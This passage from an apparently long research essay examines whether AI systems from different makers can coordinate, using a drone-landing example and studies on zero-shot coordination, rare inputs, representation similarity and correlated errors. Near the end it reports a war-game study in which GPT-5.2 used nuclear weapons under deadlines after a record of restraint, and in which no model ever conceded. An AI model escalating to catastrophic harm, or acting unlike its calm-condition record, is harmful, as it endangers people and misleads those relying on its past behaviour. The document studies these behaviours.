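Each maker would have to write its own version of any agreed method, but small differences in the code may not make the resulting conventions incompatible. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this for Other-Play. They built 22 implementations that differed in details such as the network type, the learning rate schedule and the initial weights, and trained eight agents with each. After they discarded 11 implementations whose agents played poorly even with their own partners, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between implementations, a difference well within the margin of error.

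This is encouraging for makers who can agree on Other-Play. However, the experiment used only one game, Yokai, and one research team wrote all the versions. Separate companies might interpret the method's description in ways that team didn't consider.

Wolski and colleagues did not test off-belief learning, so its robustness to such details is unknown. The method's uniqueness theorem gives some reason to expect robustness, but training only approximates the ideal solution. In the lamp game, off-belief agents at higher levels began to differ between runs, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in situations that rarely came up during training.

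### Language models that write strategies

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, instead of choosing each move itself. Hayler and colleagues gave models from five companies a description of each game and asked for programs that would work with an unseen partner. Each program contained a strategy for both roles, so the researchers could pair it with itself and then with separately written programs. Scores were clearly lower with separately written programs, even when the same model had written both.

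In the lamp game, many programs tried to find a natural order for the signals and the animals. Some put "on" before "off" and "cat" before "dog", so that a lit lamp meant a cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so that an unlit lamp meant a cat. Alphabetical order would not be a safe rule either, because it puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German.

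The programs did succeed at another game, a small relative of Hanabi, by using a shared sense of order. The first player held card 1 or 2 and could signal with actions that included A and C. The programs consistently used A for 1 and C for 2, and scored almost perfectly with unfamiliar partners. Methods such as Other-Play, which can't use the meanings of labels, would have chosen a safer but lower-scoring strategy. So models can sometimes draw a convention from what they have learned from human text. That worked here because the letters and numbers had one obvious order, while the lamp and the animals had several.

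### Conventions in conversation

Language models that can talk freely still need conventions for interpreting what they tell each other. In the maze experiment by Davidson and colleagues, two agents each received half of the map and had to agree on every move. Most of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Splitting the map explains only part of the drop, because when one model received both halves, performance fell significantly for only about a third of the models.

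The two copies of grok-3 that read coordinates in opposite orders show how such a failure can go unnoticed. The start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), refer to the same cells in either order. On a six-by-six grid, that is true of only the six cells on one diagonal, and the copies would read the other 30 differently. So they could agree on the start and goal while describing different routes between them.

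With partners from other model families, results depended on the pairing and on which model spoke first. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 out of 1 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. The stronger model's opening messages typically explained how to read the map and the coordinates. When it spoke second, it tended to adopt its partner's vaguer style.

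The odds of a disagreement were about 40% lower between two copies of the same model than between different models. But when copies did disagree, their disputes were just as likely to be about strategy or the meaning of terms as disputes between different models of comparable strength.

### Attention as a signal

Two people who can't talk to each other may still settle on the same object by watching where the other looks. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents a similar way to coordinate. In the simplest game, two agents must pick the same card out of five. Each sees the cards in its own random order and with its own random colours, so a rule such as "pick the red one" is useless. The agents have seven steps to consider the cards before each makes a private choice.

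Other-Play alone did no better than chance (20%) because it removes arbitrary conventions without replacing them. The new method, MATE, adds a record of which parts of the scene each agent's network gives weight to. Each agent receives its partner's record from the previous step, and training encourages it to focus on the card its partner will focus on next. With MATE, agents from separate training runs chose the same card 82.3% of the time.

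Benintendi and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the partner's record, or without training to focus on the cards, agents did no better than chance. Without Other-Play, they matched perfectly with their own partners but only at chance with others. A signal therefore helps unfamiliar agents coordinate only if they haven't already developed a private code for it.

The signal also needs a way to break symmetry. If both agents always copied the card the other had just looked at, they could swap cards forever. Suppose instead that each agent starts with a random card, and at every later step either copies its partner or stays put, with equal probability. Whenever they disagree, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them copies, which makes them match. They start with different cards 80% of the time, so after six of these steps they would still disagree 0.8/2⁶,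 or about 1.3%, of the time. This rule would beat MATE's 82.3%, but someone would have to give it to both agents, whereas MATE's agents learned their own.

Attention also helped in more realistic games. In a cooking game where only one agent could see the recipe, MATE scored 132 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 117 for Other-Play, although the agents' views overlapped only part of the time.

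The main obstacle for the drones is that MATE sends each agent's attention record directly to its partner. Two drones without radio contact would need a visible substitute, such as turning towards a roof before landing on it. Both makers would have to train their drones to give this signal and respond to it.

### What can supply the missing convention

Communication can settle a tie with very little information. The drones need only a single bit, such as "north", to choose between two roofs. They could exchange it before takeoff, along with a plan for losing contact. Making sure that both interpret the message in the same way is harder, but the maze experiment shows that a good opening message can help. When o3 wrote only the opening message and a weaker model took over, the weaker pair's results improved substantially. At that point o3 had seen only half of the maze, so it couldn't have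 given away the route. Its clear explanation of the coordinates led to the improvement. Bringing in o3 later was less effective.

A published rule works even if the parties have never met. The makers could agree that a drone facing several equally good sites lands on the northernmost one, and that the drone with the lower registration number goes first if only one can land at a time. The first rule handles matching and the second breaks symmetry. Publishing the rules also creates the mutual expectation, as long as each maker has good reason to trust that the others comply.

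Shared representations help the drones apply such a rule, because both must recognise the same roofs as candidates and agree that they are equally good. If A sees a crack in the northern roof that B can't see, A will go south and B will go north, even though both follow the rule correctly.

Games between competitive Hanabi players show how much taught conventions can add to the hints themselves. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) analysed games from a platform whose players publish and teach their conventions. For each card played, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then compared this with how often plays failed. The difference is the "convention gap". If 100 plays each had a 30% chance of failure but only five failed, the gap would be 25 percentage points.

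The gap was 26.2 points for the human players, compared with 1.6 for the first level of off-belief agents and 21.7 for the fifth. The people were especially far ahead at using a hint about one card to convey something about another, which a partner who hadn't learned the system wouldn't understand. A partner who just hints at useful cards also produces a gap, so the gap doesn't reflect conventions alone. It also doesn't measure skill, since the fifth-level agents scored 24.16 on average and the people 18.52.

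Hayler and colleagues tested a more general published rule for language models, a short instruction to avoid any strategy that depends on an arbitrary convention or role. In the lamp game, the rule reduced the failure rate of Grok 4.1 Fast from 53% to zero because both copies chose the safe option. But on the fragile bridge, it raised the failure rate from 14% to 30%. Solving that problem requires an arbitrary choice of who goes first, and under the rule each agent waited for the other.

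The rule also lowered scores in a ten-round version of the lamp game, where agents have time to establish a code. If they gamble on a code in the first round, they win or lose 10 points with equal probability, but both players learn from the result what the signals mean. They can then earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for an average total of 90. The safe option earns 5 per round, or 50 in total. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 without the published text, but both scored exactly 50 with it. A useful published rule must therefore specify when agents should establish a convention as well as when they should avoid one.

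Partners that interact repeatedly can learn which conventions the other knows. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) trained agents with some partners that followed a single convention and others that could switch between several. The agents learned to probe each new partner and steer it towards the best convention it could follow. They did better than earlier methods when paired with partners that knew more than one convention. Such probing is useful for cars that meet in slow traffic or drones that fly many missions together, but not for a pair that must coordinate a single landing.

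The makers can do the probing in advance by testing the actual pair together. Testing drone A with its own copies isn't enough, given the SAD agents' scores of 23.97 and 2.52. The test should include ties, situations that require different roles, and loss of contact at various points in the mission. It should also use the versions that will fly, because private fine-tuning can change how a drone responds to a tie. Ten makers would have 45 pairs to test, and whenever one maker updates its drone, nine pairs need retesting.

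## Rare inputs with high stakes

Any joint test of drones A and B will consist mostly of ordinary floods, because most floods are ordinary. The sixth premise is that the drones will also coordinate on the rare inputs that matter most, such as a dam failure at night with smoke over the town and power lines in the water.

Suppose one flood in 10,000 is a dam failure, and the drones choose different sites in every dam failure but agree in 99% of other floods. The dam failures lower their average agreement by only about 0.01 percentage points, but they can cause most of the harm. Say a mismatch does one unit of harm in an ordinary flood and 10,000 units in a dam failure. Over 10,000 missions, mismatches would do about 100 units of harm in ordinary floods and 10,000 in the single dam failure, which would account for about 99% of the total.

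Averaging can also make choices look more orderly than they are. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes how five models chose between moral principles in scenarios of varying severity. After the researchers averaged each model's choices over severity and option order, four of the five had consistent rankings, with the same principle first and the same one last. But those rankings did not match any of the models' choices before averaging. Similarly, a drone that prefers roofs in mild floods and open ground in severe ones might seem, on average, to slightly prefer roofs.

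### How many tests a bound needs

Let *p* be the unknown rate at which the drones choose different sites. The chance that *n* independent tests contain no mismatch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/*n*.

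If two drones show no mismatch in 1,000 floods, the upper bound on their mismatch rate is 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a mismatch. If one mismatch occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, and the makers need about 474,000 tests in total to reach one in 100,000. Ten makers with 45 pairs of drones would need 13.5 million tests without a mismatch, plus another 2.7 million whenever one of them updates its drone.

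Makers need far fewer tests if they know which rare floods to worry about. If they test 300 dam failures and find no mismatches, they can bound the mismatch rate in dam failures at 1%. Only one flood in 10,000 is a dam failure, so dam failures would then add at most one mismatch per million floods. Random testing would need 3 million floods without a mismatch to reach a bound that low. But targeted testing helps only with the kinds of flood that somebody has thought of.

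The 3/*n* rule requires independent tests. Simulating one dam failure 300 times with slightly different lighting teaches the makers little more than simulating it once. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of actual use. An attacker can violate this assumption by searching for disagreements, as Nanda and colleagues did for their worst-case invariance scores.

High stakes can violate it even without an attacker. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble equally likely to pay half or one and a half times its average. They measured how far below that average the sure amount could fall before the model preferred the gamble. The table shows this discount, which is larger for more cautious models.

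| Model | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

When a gamble pays $10 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 choose differently if the sure amount is between $9 and $10, a range equal to 10% of the average payoff. When it pays $10 million on average, they choose differently between $7.6 million and $9.2 million, a range of 16%. A test with small amounts would therefore underestimate how often these two models disagree about large ones. It would work better for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which became more cautious at about the same rate as the amounts grew.

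The gambles were hypothetical, and two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to neutral at every amount. But more testing at low stakes would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had answered dozens of rewordings of a small gamble almost identically, which did not show that it would become more cautious with larger ones.

### Similar representations with little information

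Nobody can list every rare flood in advance, so the argument needs a reason to expect systems to agree on untested inputs. Shared representations would provide one if they stayed both similar and informative on unfamiliar inputs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they do.

The researchers compared 59 models that process molecules, materials or proteins, including several versions of the same designs. Some read a molecule as a string of letters, and others take the positions of its atoms. They sampled 50,000 structures from each of several collections and compared the models' last hidden layers.

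The familiar inputs were inorganic materials from a collection that most of the atom-position models had trained on. The better a model was at predicting a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate model. Weak models' representations differed from those of strong models and from each other. Training data mattered more than design, since models with different designs trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same design trained on different data.

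The researchers used large organic molecules as unfamiliar inputs. Nearly all the models predicted the energies of these molecules poorly, yet their representations carried almost the same information. The representations also grouped by model design instead of by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto representations that lacked the features needed to describe such molecules.

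One of their measures, information imbalance, starts from each structure's nearest neighbour in model *f* and finds that neighbour's rank by closeness in model *g*. With *N* structures, the imbalance is

Δ(*f* → *g*) ≈ 2 × (average rank) / *N*.

It is close to 0 if the neighbours in *f* are also near the top of the ranking in *g*, and about 1 if their ranks are random. On the unfamiliar molecules, most pairs of models scored close to 0 in both directions.

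A stricter measure, which counts only pairs of structures that are among each other's 25 nearest neighbours in both models, gave the opposite result, with more agreement about the familiar materials. The two results are compatible. If a structure's nearest neighbour in one model typically ranked 500th out of 50,000 in the other, the imbalance would be only 0.02, but the neighbour would be far outside the top 25. On the unfamiliar molecules, the models seem to have agreed about the broad layout but not about which structures were most alike.

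Two models' representations can become more similar even as both models lose information about the scene. Suppose each drone's model reduces a photo to two numbers. Both models record brightness, but A's second number is the depth of the water and B's is the slope of the roof. If these three properties vary independently and by the same amount, the models' CKA is 0.5. Now smoke covers the town. Neither model was trained on smoky photos, and A's depth and B's slope no longer change from photo to photo. Only brightness still varies, so the CKA rises to 1, even though A can no longer distinguish deep water from shallow and B can no longer distinguish a steep roof from a flat one. A similar effect may also contribute to Usama and Chang's finding that language models' representations were more alike on hard problems.

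The collapse in the scientific models was probably more complicated than a loss of dimensions, since Edamadaka and colleagues estimated that representations varied in about ten independent directions on both collections. Perhaps the remaining directions tracked properties that are of little use for predicting energy. The researchers infer the loss of information mainly from the large prediction errors, because their similarity measures compare models only with one another. Large organic molecules also differ greatly from inorganic materials, whereas even a strange flood still has water, roofs and streets. The result may therefore exaggerate what would happen to the drones, but it shows that high similarity alone is not evidence of good perception.

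Low similarity to other good models can sometimes be a warning that a model will do less well beyond its tests. The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from other strong models, and one of those models clearly outperformed it on a more varied set of molecules. If a drone does well in tests but represents the town unlike any other good drone, its maker should probably suspect that it has learned something peculiar to the test floods.

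### Predicting disagreement on a single input

Different models' representations tend to be less similar for unusual inputs within a familiar subject. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) used one set of inputs to rotate many models' representations into shared coordinates, then measured this similarity separately for each new input.

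Vision models agreed most on clear, typical pictures and least on cluttered or atypical ones. Language models agreed most on everyday scenes, such as someone sitting in a chair, and least on technical statements, fragments and stray web text. The vision models disagreed on the same pictures whether Saha and colleagues compared large or small models, convolutional networks or transformers. But how much the models agreed on a picture was not significantly related to how easily people could name or recognise what it showed. A test designer's sense of which scenes are difficult may therefore be a poor guide to where drones will disagree.

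A drone might be able to detect such scenes itself. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, trained a small network to predict from one vision model's representation of a picture how many of the picture's 50 nearest neighbours other models would share. Across six choices of model, the correlation between predicted and actual overlap was 0.70 to 0.77. The network could also predict the disagreement among three other models from one model's representation, but the correlation fell to 0.58.

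This could help drones that have lost contact. Drone A could recognise that models tend to disagree about the scene in front of it, and return to base instead of landing. But the drones also have to coordinate on this decision. Suppose each returns if it predicts an overlap below 0.3. If A predicts 0.28 and B predicts 0.32, A returns and B lands alone with half of the equipment.

The predictions also get worse on unfamiliar inputs. On nine other collections of pictures, Ma and colleagues found correlations of 0.41 to 0.66. When they added noise to the original kind of picture, the correlation fell from 0.73 at the lowest level to 0.39 at the highest, which means the prediction accounted for about half of the variation in overlap under light noise and about 15% under heavy noise. Even a perfect prediction of disagreement would not reveal a flooded roof that both drones represent as dry.

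### When both systems make the same mistake

Two systems can fail on a rare input because they respond differently and don't coordinate, or because they share a blind spot and make the same mistake. Suppose a thin sheet of water covers the school roof and the football pitch is dry. Each drone misses the water 1% of the time, and a drone that misses it lands on the roof and is lost. The results depend on whether the drones make this mistake independently or always together.

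| Outcome | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both land on the pitch | 98.01% | 99% |
| One drone is lost | 1.98% | 0% |
| Both drones are lost | 0.01% | 1% |

A shared blind spot raises the success rate slightly but makes the loss of both drones 100 times as likely. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to lose two drones than one. The mission can't succeed unless *d*(*r*(*x*)) = *d*′(*r*′(*x*′)), but the equation also holds when both drones land on the flooded roof and the mission fails.

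In a pure matching game, the players only need to make the same choice, even if a shared error leads them to it. If two people win a prize for naming the same number, they still win when both choose 91 because they wrongly believe it is prime. Likewise, if two drones only need to end up together so that a rescue team can collect them, they can both mistake the same car park for a football pitch and still succeed.

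Agreeing on a wrong answer counts as failure if the result also depends on the facts, as it does when a landing site can be under water. Shared mistakes are especially harmful when the parties are supposed to check each other. Suppose two drones separately inspect a roof before a helicopter lands there, and either can call off the landing. If each drone misses water on the roof once in 100 inspections and their mistakes are independent, both miss it once in 10,000. If they share the same mistakes, both miss it once in 100, and the second inspection adds nothing.

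Tieman and Markou use a measure that separates the two failures. It is the share of cases with at least one wrong model in which both models give the same wrong answer. In the landing example, this is 0.5% for independent mistakes and 100% for shared ones. A low score on rare floods would suggest that the makers should work on coordination, while a high score would suggest that they should work on perception.

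Some models share large blind spots. Kim and colleagues report that a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a test in which four language models judged whether each of 300 writing systems had each of ten features. All four were wrong on 172 of at most 3,000 items. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly, each model would have to be wrong about half the time to produce that many shared errors, which is no better than guessing.

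### Several developers' models in the same crisis

Medical triage offers perhaps the clearest high-stakes comparison of different developers' models, because a model's risk estimates can be measured separately from its recommendations. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek 576 written cases, 64 of them emergencies. They asked for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation.

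The models were all very good at ranking the patients. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they assigned the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. Without instructions about priorities, they also recommended emergency care for 94% to 100% of the emergencies. But they recommended it for 12% to 28% of the patients who didn't need it, so the most and least cautious models must have disagreed about at least 80 of those 512 patients.

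The difference is mostly one of decision rules. If missing an emergency is *c* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a model should refer anyone whose probability of an emergency is above

1 / (1 + *c*).

With *c* = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with *c* = 10 it is about 9%. Two models that both give a patient a 30% chance of an emergency will therefore make opposite recommendations if one uses *c* = 1 and the other uses *c* = 10. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' default values of *c* varied widely, even between reasoning settings of the same model.

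Telling every model which *c* to use would help, but it would not make them behave identically. With reasoning switched on, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed such instructions closely, while the Claude models moved in the right direction but less than instructed. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so two models could apply the same threshold and still refer different patients.

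Simulated nuclear crises produced both kinds of failure. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 games. Each turn, both players forecast the other's move, then chose their own at the same time. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. The models mostly forecast each other fairly well, but in two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini's side. GPT-5.2's behavior in calm conditions had become a misleading guide to what it would do under pressure.

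Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. If the decisions were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of concessions below 0.5%. But decisions within a game depend on one another, and with 21 games, the rule can only put the share of games with a concession below about 14%. The instructions may explain part of the result, since they described backing down as disastrous in several scenarios. Still, a shared refusal to give way leads to the worst outcome when two agents meet at a bridge that holds only one.

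High average agreement on moral questions can hide a group of cases where models often disagree. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to models from five developers. All five gave the same verdict in 79 of them. In the other 21, which included torture to find a bomb and the use of autonomous weapons, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed. Over all 100 scenarios, a pair of models agreed about 90% of the time. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports a similar average, 91% agreement between frontier models' ethical verdicts.

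The agreement figure for the 21 disputed scenarios is less bad than it sounds, because Madur selected them for disagreement. If any of the five models dissents from a yes-or-no verdict, at most six of the ten pairs of models can agree, so the average of 5.4 agreeing pairs means that most of these scenarios had a single dissenter. With reasoning switched on, the average rose to 6.7, but some rise was likely anyway, because scenarios picked for low agreement tend to show more agreement when measured again. Reasoning also broke the consensus in four of the other 79 scenarios, and agreement over the whole set hardly changed.

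In a much larger study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models from four developers more than 300,000 requests, each written to force a choice between two legitimate values. On over 220,000 of them, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 12 models form 66 pairs. If each pair disagreed on only 2% of requests, independently of the others, at least one pair would still disagree on about 74% of them. More informatively, most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000 requests, nearly a quarter of the total. Many of the requests were fairly mundane, such as one asking for an overconfident business pitch, so the study is better evidence of how models handle conflicts between values than of how they handle emergencies.

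None of these studies rewarded the models for making the same choice, and telling them to coordinate might have raised agreement. But in a real emergency, a model may lack information about whether another system faces the same decision, or which system does.

### Whether stronger models meet fewer surprises

This problem might matter less each year, because stronger models train on a wider range of data and so encounter fewer inputs unlike it. The study of scientific models partly supports this. The organic molecules were unfamiliar only because most of the models had not trained on anything like them, and Edamadaka and colleagues recommend more varied training data. Similarly, if both drone makers added thousands of dam failures to their training data, dam failures would no longer be unfamiliar.

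The share of unfamiliar inputs can fall while their number rises. If better training makes them ten times rarer but the drones fly 100 times as many missions, they will encounter ten times as many unfamiliar inputs. People also tend to use more competent models in harder conditions. An owner who would have grounded an early drone during a night-time dam failure may well send out a better one.

Models can also disagree about values when the problem is familiar. All five of Madur's models had almost certainly met the problem of torture and ticking bombs in training, since philosophers have written about it for decades, but they still disagreed about it. Madur suggests that some of the agreement on other classic dilemmas came from memorising the accepted answer, which would not help with a new dilemma. In the gambling experiment, increasing only the amount of money changed the frontier models'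 choices.

Improving individual systems can even make joint failures more common. Suppose two drones each miss water on a roof 4% of the time, independently, so that both miss it 0.16% of the time. Their successors each miss it only 1% of the time, but when one does, the other has a 50% chance of missing it too. Both successors therefore miss it 0.5% of the time, about three times as often as the original pair. These numbers are invented, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

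Researchers could test the reply by withholding one kind of flood, such as dam failures, from the training data of small, medium and large models from several makers. They would then measure each model's accuracy on those floods, how often pairs of models choose the same site, and how similar their representations are. If the reply is right, the larger models should be more accurate on the withheld floods and agree more often. If similarity rises with size but accuracy does not, the larger models have only come to share the same weakness on those floods.
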